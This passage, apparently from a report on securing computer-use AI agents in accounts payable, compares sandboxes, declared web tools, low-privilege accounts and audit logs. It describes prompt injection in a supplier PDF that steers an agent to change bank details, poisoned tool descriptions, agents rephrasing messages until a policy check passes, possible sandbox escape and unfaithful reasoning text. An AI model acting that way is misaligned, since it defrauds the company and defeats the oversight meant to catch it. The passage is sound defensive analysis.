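D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both actions, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Two actions in different departments meet only at the top of the tree, where D is 0, so with an F of 1.5 their distance is 0.75. Two actions on separate systems within Finance meet one level down, so their distance is at most 0.25, even with an F of 2. If two agents can communicate, or if one can write where the other reads, Parisel's method flags one agent's influence on the other when the greatest distance between the relevant actions reaches a threshold the company sets.

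The method would flag the invoice and marketing agents at a threshold of 0.5. It would not flag two Finance agents, one that enters invoices and one that approves payments, even though together they could commit fraud. To catch them, the company would have to set the threshold much lower and review more harmless pairs. Parisel presents the method as a formal model for planning permissions and does not test it on real agents.

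### Declared tools

Another option is for the website to tell the agent which operations it offers, so that the agent has less need to click. WebMCP, which Chrome for Developers (2026) describes as a proposed web standard, lets a page register tools in its JavaScript code or in annotations on its existing forms. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a booking page. Its "bookSlot" tool takes a date, a time, a name and an email address, and is marked as making a change. The supplier portal could register a similar tool:

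| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | submitInvoice |
| Description | Submit an approved supplier invoice |
| Inputs | Supplier number, invoice number, amount, reference of the scanned delivery note |
| Read-only | No |

The agent could then enter an invoice with one call instead of a dozen rounds of screenshots and clicks. The harness would receive the name "submitInvoice" and the amount, so it could apply a rule as easily as an API gateway does.

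Declared tools do not remove the agent's inherited access. According to *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the draft, the browser runs each tool inside the page with the user's session, so the portal would still apply the clerk's role and record the clerk's name. An agent that can call submitInvoice can also still open the bank details form if it is able to click on the page. To prevent this, the company would have to turn off the agent's clicking on the portal or keep a check such as CELLMATE underneath the interface.

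A tool gateway can restore more of what the company lost by giving the agent its own credential, counting its calls and logging them under its name. The agent sends its calls through the gateway to a tool server outside the browser. OpenAI advises companies to keep a registry of approved tools and to use a gateway to block the rest. It also warns that an update may let a read-only tool change data, so the new action should stay blocked until someone has reviewed it. Companies also need to control the tools' names and descriptions, because *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that altered descriptions can change what an agent decides to do.

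### Adoption of WebMCP

Almost no websites used WebMCP in the spring of 2026. *A Developer's Guide to WebMCP* (Nnorukam, 2026) reports a May scan of 111,076 of the 200,000 most popular websites, which found none that used it. The scan looked for a particular header in the websites' replies, so it could have missed tools that pages register in JavaScript.

Large companies have since adopted WebMCP. OpenAI added support to ChatGPT's desktop browser in August (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Adds WebMCP Support For Interactive Websites*). Weiss, who worked on Shopify's storefront tools, writes in *Why WebMCP matters* (2026) that the company, whose software runs online shops, has released tools for its storefronts and checkout. Chrome and Edge were running public trials in early November, while the makers of Firefox and Safari had not settled their positions.

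*WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) notes that WebMCP is a draft from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and is not on the consortium's standards track. Its developers have already removed or replaced several functions, so a portal that adopts it now may have to rewrite its tools.

Chrome for Developers lists further limits of WebMCP. It is designed mainly for a browser with a person present, which doesn't suit an invoice agent that runs overnight. Complex websites may need substantial changes to support it, and an agent must visit a website to find out whether it has any tools.

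MCP tool servers are far more common. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use.

Most of these tools do little for software that has only a screen. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a finding by Mastouri and colleagues that 92% of MCP tools are bare wrappers around an existing API. The supplier portal's API can't attach a delivery note, so a wrapper around it can't either. WebMCP could fill that gap because it can use the web form, but only if the portal's developers add it. An agent can use an old Windows accounting program only through its screen. The program has no web page on which to declare a tool, and if its maker has gone out of business, there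 may be nobody who can add an API for a tool server to wrap.

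## Running the agent in a sandboxed session

A sandboxed session is a separate machine, browser or desktop session that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A company can set one up without help from the application's developer, so it can use a sandbox even if it can't add an API to its old accounting program. The sandbox can protect a clerk's computer well, but it does much less to protect systems outside it that the agent uses, such as a supplier portal.

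### Four ways to separate the agent

The common forms of sandboxed session differ in how much of the clerk's computer the agent can reach. This table assumes typical settings and that nobody has copied the clerk's files or logins into the sandbox.

| Form | Files | Cookies | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Any file the clerk can open, through the browser's upload window | Those in the new profile | The browser | Everything the clerk's computer can reach |
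| Separate operating-system account and desktop | The account's own files and shared folders | Those in the new account | Programs available to all users of the computer | Everything the clerk's computer can reach |
| Virtual machine | Files on its own disk and any folder the company shares with it | Those created inside it | Programs the company puts on it | Often the same as the clerk's computer, unless the company restricts it |
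| Hosted remote browser | Files that someone uploads | Those created inside it | The browser and perhaps a few others | The public internet, but usually not the company's internal network |

A browser profile is a set of cookies, saved passwords and extensions, and a new one takes about a minute to create. If the clerk logs in to only the portal in the new profile, an agent confined to that profile can't use the clerk's email account. But the new profile and the clerk's usual one belong to the same Windows account, so an agent that operates the whole desktop can open the usual one.

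Running an agent under a separate operating-system account keeps it out of the user's files, just as separate accounts stop people who share a computer from opening each other's files. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, an essay on the security of personal agents, recommends treating an agent as another user of the computer. The agent would have its own home folder and no administrator rights, and would get access to other folders only when a task required it. The essay points out that people rarely share the full privileges of their accounts, even with people they trust.

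A virtual machine is software that imitates a complete computer, with its own operating system and disk. The same essay mentions a Google agent that accidentally wiped a user's entire disk. In a virtual machine, that mistake would have destroyed only the virtual disk, which is easy to replace. Containers are a lighter alternative that developers often use for coding agents. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) notes that containers share the core of the host computer's operating system and often leave out parts of a working desktop, such as browser profiles.

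A hosted remote browser runs on a provider's servers. Microsoft's Copilot Studio offers one in preview, with Edge and the applications built into Windows. According to Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs*, it is outside the customer's own identity and device-management systems, and it can't run custom desktop programs or reach the customer's internal resources. Microsoft doesn't recommend it for production use.

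OpenAI's Operator also used a remote browser, but this didn't prevent the attack that Meng and colleagues describe, because the user was logged in to both GitHub and Hacker News.

### Windows agent workspace

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agent workspace, the company's version of the separate account and desktop. The feature is off until an administrator turns it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. Windows then gives the agent its own account and a second session with its own desktop, where it can click and type while the clerk keeps working. Microsoft considers this more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine.

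The programs the agent operates also run under its account. This lets Windows distinguish the agent's work from the clerk's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The clerk can watch the agent, take over from it, or revoke its access.

The agent starts with little access to the clerk's files. When it requests more, Windows asks the clerk to share six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The clerk can always allow this, never allow it, or have Windows ask every time. Consent lets the agent read and change files in all six folders, so a clerk who wants to share the invoices in Downloads would also share a salary spreadsheet in Documents.

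The company can avoid this by refusing access to the six folders and putting approved invoices in a folder that it shares with the agent's account. Windows lets people share files with an agent's account as they would with a colleague's. The agent can also open any folder available to every user who signs in to the computer, so the company should check what those folders contain.

By default, the agent can run any program that an administrator has installed for all users. If the old accounting program is one of these, the agent can open it without asking, although the program may require its own password. An administrator can limit the agent's options by installing programs only for particular users or agents. The agent can probably open Edge too, but the clerk's cookies are in a part of the clerk's profile outside the six folders, so the portal would show the agent its login page.

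Agent workspace is a poor choice for payments because Microsoft's documentation, last updated in December 2025, still describes it as a preview for Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

A related Microsoft product, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), became generally available in October 2026. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that an agent may use, and MXC runs the agent's work in a container that enforces the list. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement, explains why the list is kept outside the agent's control: "An agent cannot be its own security authority."

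Running an agent in a sandbox does not guarantee safety. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents that can use a person's files, email and other accounts. Several of the agents' protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so no stronger boundary protected it. This included Nvidia's NemoClaw, which is designed to run an existing agent inside a secure environment. Pirch and colleagues conclude that operating these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

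MXC can isolate a single process or a whole Windows session. Process isolation suits an agent that runs code and needs a quick result. Session isolation is closer to what the invoice agent needs, because it gives the agent its own account, desktop, clipboard and input devices, and stops it from typing into the clerk's windows. However, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) said in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which may not suit an agent that works by clicking. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) lists isolated sessions among the options in the full release, along with Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine.

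A container may also enclose only part of an agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives the example of a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and code can run inside containers. If the invoice agent worked this way, a container could stop a script the agent wrote from deleting the clerk's files, but the agent's clicks would still go to the clerk's browser.

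MXC has an audit mode that records every resource an agent tries to use, which helps developers write a suitable list. Spcnet.it warns that this mode effectively switches the sandbox off. So the company could run it with invoices it had written itself, but a real supplier's PDF might contain a prompt injection. Central management was also incomplete at release. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that administrators would "soon" be able to control the containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service.

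### Dedicated machines

A company that doesn't want to wait for these features can give the agent its own computer. Copilot Studio lets an agent run in the hosted browser, on a machine the company owns, or on a Cloud PC, which is a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft advises customers who use their own machine to dedicate it to the agent, because a person working on the same machine would interrupt the agent. If several jobs need the same machine, they queue.

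Microsoft advises running the agent on a dedicated machine, with an account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Both matter because the agent could still reach other systems if an administrator stays logged in to them on that machine.

Windows 365 for Agents provides Cloud PCs for agents to run on. If an attacker takes over the agent, Microsoft expects the damage to stay within a disposable machine separate from the user's. The service became generally available in 2026, although Copilot Studio's documentation still labels its Cloud PC pools a preview. Unlike the hosted browser, these machines can be enrolled in a company's own identity and device-management systems.

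An agent on a Cloud PC can use a work account to open the company's documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. This access makes the Cloud PC more useful but somewhat less isolated. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that lets agents use applications on a customer's premises under the agents' own identities. That could give the invoice agent access to the old accounting program. It would also open a path from the Cloud PC into the company's network, so the company should limit that path to the one program.

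Deleting the machine after each job removes any malicious files the agent downloaded and the browser's copy of the session cookie. It doesn't end the session on the portal's server, so the agent should log out first.

An agent may also escape its sandbox. Microsoft cites research showing that language models are developing this ability. It considers micro-VMs (lightweight virtual machines with hardware-backed isolation) well suited to higher-risk work. Spcnet.it lists MXC's micro-VMs for Windows 11 as experimental.

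### How much of a computer an agent needs

Huang and colleagues measured how much access an agent could do without. They recorded which files and system calls people and agents used in OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks in browsers, office programs and other software. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

An ordinary machine offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks used about a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. An agent therefore doesn't need most of what a normal desktop makes available to it for such tasks.

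Huang and colleagues record which resources an application uses while a person operates it, then allow an agent using the same application only those resources. The agent has no part in writing the list, so a compromised agent can't add to it. The recordings miss some of what agents need, because agents also use automation tools that people don't, such as a program that simulates a mouse. The researchers would write separate policies for tasks that change the operating system or install software, because those tasks need such irregular access.

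These limits would keep the invoice agent away from the clerk's private files and passwords, but they can't separate a good entry in the portal from a bad one. Typing an invoice amount and typing a new bank account number use the same browser, files and system calls.

### Trying an action on a copy

A sandbox can also let the company undo an agent's mistakes. Huang and colleagues' TClone system copies a live Linux desktop, including its open windows, running programs, files and clipboard. The agent works on the copy while the person continues on the original. If the result is good, TClone merges it into the original or replaces the original with the copy. If not, TClone discards the copy or returns it to an earlier version.

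Copying everything in memory each time would be slow, so TClone lets the original and the copy share the same data until one of them changes it. It pauses the original briefly to record which programs are running and how they relate, rebuilds them in a separate container, and lets both continue. When the agent edits a document, TClone makes a private copy of only the parts that change. It also writes a full record to disk in the background for later recovery.

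In tests on more than 600 tasks, agents finished up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with virtual machines, and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU, a standard tool for saving and restoring Linux programs. With 16 copies at once, copying took about 10 seconds with TClone and more than 50 with CRIU. This makes it practical for an agent to try several approaches in parallel and keep the one that worked. The tests measured speed and memory use, so they don't show how well the copies would contain an attacker.

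Running the agent in a copy of the desktop protects only what is inside the copy. TClone can restore a document the agent overwrote, but Huang and colleagues say it can't take back an email or an online payment. Copying a desktop where someone is logged in to the supplier portal can also add a risk. TClone closes the copy's connections to outside servers, but the browser still has the session cookie and can open new ones. If the agent tried three ways of entering an invoice in three copies, the portal could receive the same invoice three times, and deleting two of the copies would not remove any of them.

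Huang and colleagues suggest restricting a copy's network access, delaying its outside actions, or requiring approval before it contacts a remote service. Cutting off the network wouldn't work for the portal, because each page of the form comes from the portal's server. The company could let the copy load pages and hold back only the final request, but it would need something like CELLMATE to recognise that request.

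TClone's approach suits the accounting program better, if the program keeps its records on the same computer. The agent could enter 40 invoices in a copy, someone could check the totals, and the company could keep or discard the whole batch. TClone runs on Linux, so the company would need a similar system for Windows.

### Inside the portal

Microsoft divides the question "Can the agent do this?" into several others, including what authority the person asking has and what the agent's execution environment can reach. A sandbox limits what the environment can reach, but once the agent logs in to a portal, its authority there comes from the account it used.

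Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to a new virtual machine that contains only a browser and a folder of approved invoices. The clerk logs the agent in to the portal and goes back to other work. The agent then opens the fraudulent supplier's PDF, which mentions a new bank account in small print.

The sandbox would stop the agent from following an instruction to copy the clerk's salary spreadsheet, because the file is on a different computer. If the agent installed a malicious program, the damage would probably stay in the virtual machine. But the instruction in the small print is to change supplier 4471's bank details, and the virtual machine sends that request like any other. Even though the sandbox works as designed, the portal accepts the change, as it did when the agent worked in the clerk's own browser.

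The same would happen with a Cloud PC, a hosted browser or a separate Windows account. A credential vault would keep the clerk's password from the agent's model, but the session would still have the clerk's permissions.

### Outbound limits and a low-privilege account

The company can also limit which servers the virtual machine may contact and give the agent a low-privilege portal account to restrict what it may do after it logs in.

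*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* recommends sending all of an agent's traffic through a proxy, a server that passes requests on to the internet. The proxy allows only listed destinations, ports and protocols, and can log traffic and limit its rate. MXC can apply a similar rule on the computer itself by allowing outgoing connections only to destinations listed in its policy.

The invoice agent's list of allowed network destinations would need only the portal, any separate login service the portal uses, and the provider of the agent's model if the harness sends screenshots from inside the virtual machine. Adding the clerk's webmail so that the agent can collect invoices would be a mistake, because the agent could also use it to send data out. The company could instead have another program save approved invoices in a folder that the agent can read but not change.

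Unlike Copilot Studio's allow list, outbound limits stop the agent from opening an unlisted site, so it can't send out a supplier's account number in a web address. But the limits can't stop data from leaving through a permitted site. If the portal can email reports to any address, the agent could email the supplier list to someone outside the company.

A dedicated machine also makes network filtering more precise. Meng and colleagues worried that a network filter might block the user's traffic along with the agent's, but everything that leaves this virtual machine comes from the agent. The company can limit the agent's traffic rate without slowing down the clerk. With an ordinary proxy, the company can see that encrypted traffic is going to the portal, but it can't distinguish an invoice from a change of bank details. A proxy that decrypts the traffic would make that possible, but the company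 would then have to protect a server that handles the agent's session cookies.

The low-privilege account is simpler. If the agent logs in as invoice-agent, with a role that only permits entering invoices, the portal itself rejects the change of bank details. The table shows what the small print could cause the agent to do as the company adds each control, assuming the clerk's email is open only on the clerk's own desktop.

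| Instruction in the small print | Clerk's own desktop | Virtual machine with clerk's login | Outbound limits added | Invoice-only account added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the clerk's salary spreadsheet | Possible | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Send a message from the clerk's email | Possible | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Export the supplier list and upload it to an attacker's site | Possible | Possible | Upload prevented | Prevented |
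| Change supplier 4471's bank account | Possible | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
| Create an invoice that nobody approved | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The invoice-only account does the most to limit the damage the agent can do in the portal, even without a sandbox. If the company has time for only one of these controls before the agent starts work, it should create that account. The virtual machine is more useful when the agent uses desktop programs, opens files from strangers or runs code. None of these controls stops a false invoice, because the agent's job is to create invoices. The company still needs to check each invoice separately against the manager's approval before paying it.

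## What an audit record has to prove

Even with an invoice-only account and a locked-down machine, the agent can enter €1,840 for an invoice that the manager approved at €1,480. Once the company notices, it has to work out what went wrong from whatever records its systems kept. An investigator may need those records to establish five things:

- what happened, step by step
- who did it, the agent or the clerk
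- on whose authority, meaning who asked for the work and what they allowed
- what changed in the company's data
- that nobody has altered the record since

An audit record can show exactly what was done without showing who did it. If an agent creates an invoice in a portal while logged in as a clerk, the portal's log records which invoice was created but attributes it to the clerk.

### Attribution and non-repudiation

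Attribution means linking an action to the person or program that performed it. Non-repudiation also requires evidence strong enough that the responsible party can't credibly deny the action later. A digital signature can meet this standard if only one party holds the signing key.

Microsoft lists non-repudiation as a goal for agents in Windows and defines it as every agent action being "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". That definition is closer to attribution. Even if a company's log perfectly separated the agent's clicks from a clerk's, a supplier could still suspect the company of editing it. Microsoft partly addresses this with a separate principle, that Windows should be able to verify an agent's activities with a tamper-evident log, meaning one that reveals later changes.

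The clerk's login provides neither, because no downstream log can separate an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses (Oswal and Cadeddu, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, 2026).

Giving the agent its own portal account lets the portal's log identify which actions the agent took, but doesn't prove that anyone authorized them, because the log still wouldn't show which clerk started the job or what the clerk asked for.

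### Three records of one invoice

Suppose the agent is working in the clerk's own browser. At 09:14 it misreads €1,480 as €1,840 in a PDF from supplier 4471 and saves the wrong amount in the portal. Three programs might record this.

The portal's log describes the change to its database:

| Time | User | Action | Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | clerk-07 | Create invoice | INV-2207, supplier 4471 | No record | €1,840, awaiting payment approval |

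The agent harness keeps a transcript of what the model received and produced:

| Time | Task | Instruction | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:06 | T-5120 | From clerk-07: enter the invoices in the Approved folder | The invoice total is €1,840 and the form is complete | Click at (246, 1023) |

A monitoring program on the clerk's computer, or the harness itself, records the screen:

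| Time | Machine | Windows account | Window | Input | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:06 | FIN-PC-12 | clerk-07 | Portal, new invoice | Click generated by software | The form shows 1,840 and the PDF beside it shows €1,480 |

The investigator needs the portal's log, the transcript and the screenshot. The log alone suggests that the clerk mistyped an amount. The transcript shows that the agent made the error, and the screenshot shows that the correct figure was visible when the agent clicked.

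| Question | Portal's log | Harness transcript | Screen record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The final step only | Every step the agent requested | What was on the display at each step |
| Who did it? | The clerk's account | The agent | The agent, if the program can recognise simulated input |
| On whose authority? | No answer | The clerk's instruction | No answer |
| What changed? | The old and new values | Only what the agent believed it had done | Only what the page displayed |
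| Has anyone altered it? | Depends on who can edit the log | Depends on who can edit the transcript | Depends on who can edit the recording |

The entry for simulated input doesn't reliably show whether an agent acted. Windows marks clicks that software injects, but remote-control programs can produce the same mark. An agent that acts from inside the browser may not generate any Windows input.

The model generated the text in the reasoning column, and a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Here the text helps the investigator find the misreading, which the screenshot then confirms. Without the screenshot, it would be weaker evidence.

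None of the three records contains the manager's approval. The clerk told the agent to enter approved invoices, so the instruction doesn't mention €1,480 either. To show that the agent exceeded its authority, the investigator needs a fourth record, from whichever system the manager used to approve the invoice.

### Joining the records

The harness gave this job the identifier T-5120 when the clerk started it. If the screen recorder stores the same identifier with each image, anyone can retrieve the transcript and the screenshots together. The approval system could store the identifier too if the company creates a separate task for each approved invoice.

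The portal is harder to include because it doesn't track tasks. The agent could type T-5120 into the invoice's reference field, and the portal would save it with the invoice. But the bank details form may have no such field, and a prompt injection might cause the agent to leave the identifier out. Without the identifier, the investigator has to match records by account, machine and time. This works while only the agent is active, but it is less reliable if the agent and the clerk save changes in the same session within a second of each other, or if the computer's clock differs from the portal's.

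Matching the transcript to the portal's log could settle the earlier dispute about supplier 4471's bank account, where the clerk blamed the agent three weeks after the change. If the portal logged the change at 10:22:31 and the transcript shows the agent clicking "Save" on the bank details page one second earlier, the agent almost certainly made the change. If the transcript shows no activity at that time, suspicion falls on the clerk, but only if the transcript is complete. An investigator can rely on a missing entry only if they know the system would have recorded the event.

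### Session replay in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio keeps a fairly full audit record. According to Microsoft's *Monitor computer use*, the log of each run contains a session replay, a series of screenshots that an investigator can step through. The log also records the type, coordinates and time of each action, the websites and desktop programs the agent visited, and the credentials it used. A summary gives the instruction, the machine, the Windows login, and the number of times the agent asked a person for help.

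The credentials matter most for attribution because they show which portal account the agent used. Someone could then match the agent's record to the portal's own log by account and time. The replay doesn't include the portal's database, so it can show a "Saved" message but not what the portal stored.

By default, Copilot Studio keeps these detailed logs for seven days. In the bank account dispute, the replay would have disappeared two weeks before anyone looked for it. Some evidence might survive in the agent's ordinary transcripts, which also include basic logs and screenshots and have separate settings. An administrator can keep the detailed logs longer or forever, which uses more storage. The administrator can also leave out the screenshots to save space, but that would remove the image needed to explain the €1,840.

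Who can open the records matters as well as how long they are kept. Microsoft's slide deck *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, from the preview period, said that only the agent's owner could open the saved screenshots and messages. If the clerk built the agent, only one side of the dispute would be able to open this evidence. Administrators can now have audit logs of each run sent to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, where investigators can search them, but they have to turn this on.

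Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* promotes the replay and logs as a "defensible compliance trail". They are good evidence of what the agent saw and clicked, but Copilot Studio may not log everything that matters. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that for about four weeks in 2025, the product failed to log four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation said it logged. One was switching off an agent's conversation logging, so someone with editing rights could have done that without leaving a record of the change.

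Microsoft fixed the logging of all four changes to an agent's settings by October 2025. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, then found that Copilot Studio was again logging two of them inconsistently, and this was still true in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Because logs can have gaps like these, a company should perform a few known actions and check that each one appears in the log. The gaps affected only settings changes, so they aren't evidence that the session replay misses clicks.

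### Audit coverage for Claude Cowork

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office tasks. In March 2026, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (Anthropic, 2026) warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, which customers use to retrieve records for investigations. Cowork stored conversation history on each user's computer, where administrators couldn't export it centrally. Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

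By August, the Compliance API covered Cowork. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta in which each session record contains the prompts, responses, tool calls, timestamps and a verified user ID. The API has since added coverage of Claude in Chrome, the browser extension.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Retrieve session transcripts*, the transcripts replace each image with a short placeholder. For an agent that works from screenshots, this brings back the semantic gap, because an investigator might find a click at (246, 1023) and have no way to see which button was there. The transcripts also omit the model's thinking and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. If the company put its rules for the agent in the system prompt, the transcript wouldn't show whether the agent had received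 them.

Anthropic builds the record of a local session from the requests that reach its servers, so it covers the instructions Claude received and the replies it sent, but not everything that happened on the user's computer. If a script that Claude wrote deleted a file and reported nothing back, the deletion would not appear. Inputs and results are cut at 10,000 bytes unless the investigator requests more. Some sessions never appear, such as Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud and sessions under a zero-retention agreement.

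Local transcripts last six years by default, which is far better than seven days. They can also contain unmasked passwords and personal data, so a company that keeps them for years has another sensitive archive to protect.

Cowork can also stream events to a server the company runs, using a common format called OpenTelemetry. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes an identifier shared by every event that follows from a single user prompt, which works much like T-5120. The events also record whether the user approved each action or Cowork went ahead under existing permissions, which is direct evidence of authority that few other logs have. With current default settings, the stream omits the text of prompts and the inputs to tools, so the company would learn that Cowork used a tool at 09:14:06 without anyone approving it, but not what it typed.

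Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says that events and transcripts carry the same user account identifier, so a company can match them. The company would still have to get the screenshots from somewhere else.

### Chrome's history labels

Berschadski writes that when Chrome's built-in agent opens pages in the background, the browser tags them as agent actions in its history, where any employee can find them. The agent also keeps a work log in the tab that lets the employee follow its reasoning.

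The tag distinguishes the agent's page visits from the clerk's when both use the same browser and cookies. If supplier 4471's bank details page appears in the history at 10:22 with an agent tag, the clerk has some support for blaming the agent. But the history lists only the pages opened, not the changes saved on them. It is also stored in the clerk's own profile, where the clerk can normally delete it unless company policy prevents this. The company might use the tags as a quick first check, but it would need the portal's log to find out what changed.

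### Rules that a log can't answer

A record may contain thousands of entries and still fail to show whether the agent broke a rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, analyse this problem by asking what an auditor needs in order to reach a verdict. They write the verdict as a set of five parts:

**V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)**

| Part | Auditor's question | Example for the invoice agent |
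|---|---|---|
| s | What happened? | Someone saved new bank details for supplier 4471 |
| c | In what context? | The portal had rejected an earlier attempt |
| ν | Did it comply with the rules? | No, because a second employee had to approve it |
| r | Who was responsible? | The agent, working for clerk-07 |
| σ | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Each entry has a signature |

Context is the part conventional logs are most likely to lack. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or rephrased its message until it passed the check. The auditor would face the same question if an invoice agent failed to change a bank account through the form and then succeeded through the bulk upload.

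Nian and colleagues say an audit record may show that an action complied with a rule, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains. Suppose every change of bank details needs a second employee's approval, but the portal's log has no column for approvals. However many changes the company logs, it can't tell from the log whether any of them broke the rule. The company should therefore write down its rules first, then check that its logs contain the fields those rules depend on.

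The result applies only to rules that a program can check mechanically. Nian and colleagues' method can't determine whether an agent followed a reasonable rule such as "The agent must not reveal information that could identify a customer."

Keeping good records doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues tested their own program, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it, and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to choose each click. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But Aegis records the tool's name and its full inputs, and for a screen-operating agent those may be just "click" and a pair of coordinates. Its record of the invoice would have the same weakness as a transcript without screenshots.

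The group also hid a statistical signal in the text that each of several agents wrote, so that evidence could be recovered if logs went missing. Across the settings they tested, they attributed 82% to 87% of the text fragments to the right agent. When they removed the agents' names, the figure fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method would probably not help with an invoice, because a supplier number and an amount are too short to carry much of a signal.

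The researchers got all of these results with their own tools, and they have not carried out a complete audit on a working system. The results show that the parts are practical, but not yet that a company could combine them into a record that would hold up in a dispute.

### When the operator keeps the log

Oswal and Cadeddu raise the more basic objection that an ordinary log is written, stored and displayed by the party whose behaviour is in question. Such a log is fine for fixing bugs but weak evidence in a dispute. If the supplier sues over a missing payment, the company will produce its own agent's log, which the supplier has no particular reason to believe.

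Nian and colleagues rank protections against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log accepts only new entries, so nobody can delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 links the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It is practically impossible to find a different text with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

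**h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))**

If someone changes entry 12, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in entry 13. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. At level 3 the system also signs the entries, so someone without the signing key can't produce a convincing replacement, and an outsider can check the log without relying on the system that made it.

Oswal and Cadeddu, who built a log of this kind, acknowledge that an operator who controls both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. The chain can't prevent this, but anyone who holds an earlier copy can detect it. The invoice company could send its latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night. If it later rewrote an entry made before a fingerprint was sent, the fingerprints would not match.

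An operator could also leave out inconvenient entries, and the remaining records could still all have valid signatures. Oswal and Cadeddu say that an export must state which period it covers and whether it is complete, and that if the software can't tell whether it is complete, it should report the export as incomplete. They admit that their own software once got this wrong. They work for Aurite AI, which develops this kind of system, and they report no measured results from customers.

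A signature can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the page displays a green tick but the invoice wasn't saved, the harness may still record "invoice saved", and signing the entry preserves the mistake. Two unsigned logs from parties with different interests may therefore be better evidence than one signed log. The portal's operator has little reason to protect the company's agent, and the harness can't edit the portal's database log.

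Where the record is kept affects how much it proves, and to whom. In March, Cowork's history was on the clerk's computer, where the clerk, or perhaps the agent, might have been able to change it. Anthropic now records local sessions on its own servers and gives customers read-only access to the transcripts. That makes them much stronger evidence in a dispute between the clerk and their employer. They would be weaker evidence in a dispute about whether Anthropic's model was at fault, because Anthropic keeps the log of its own product.

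### How many companies can trace their agents

Many companies say they can't yet trace everything their agents do. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions across all their environments (*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% couldn't at all, and 16% were unsure.

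The group surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, sells identity management software, so it has an interest in finding a problem. The survey is also more than a year old in a fast-moving field. On the other hand, 28% may overstate how many companies can identify a responsible person, because the question was about tracing actions "to a human or system". A company that could trace its invoices no further than an account called svc-invoices could have answered yes.

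A second survey by the same group, commissioned by the identity company Aembit, is closer to the clerk's situation. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes the same 68% as unable to do so "very clearly". If the question used that wording, the headline exaggerates, because the 68% would include respondents who could tell them apart fairly well. In the same survey, 31% said that their agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity, as the invoice agent does in the clerk's session.

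*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. The review finds few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

### HIPAA's audit controls

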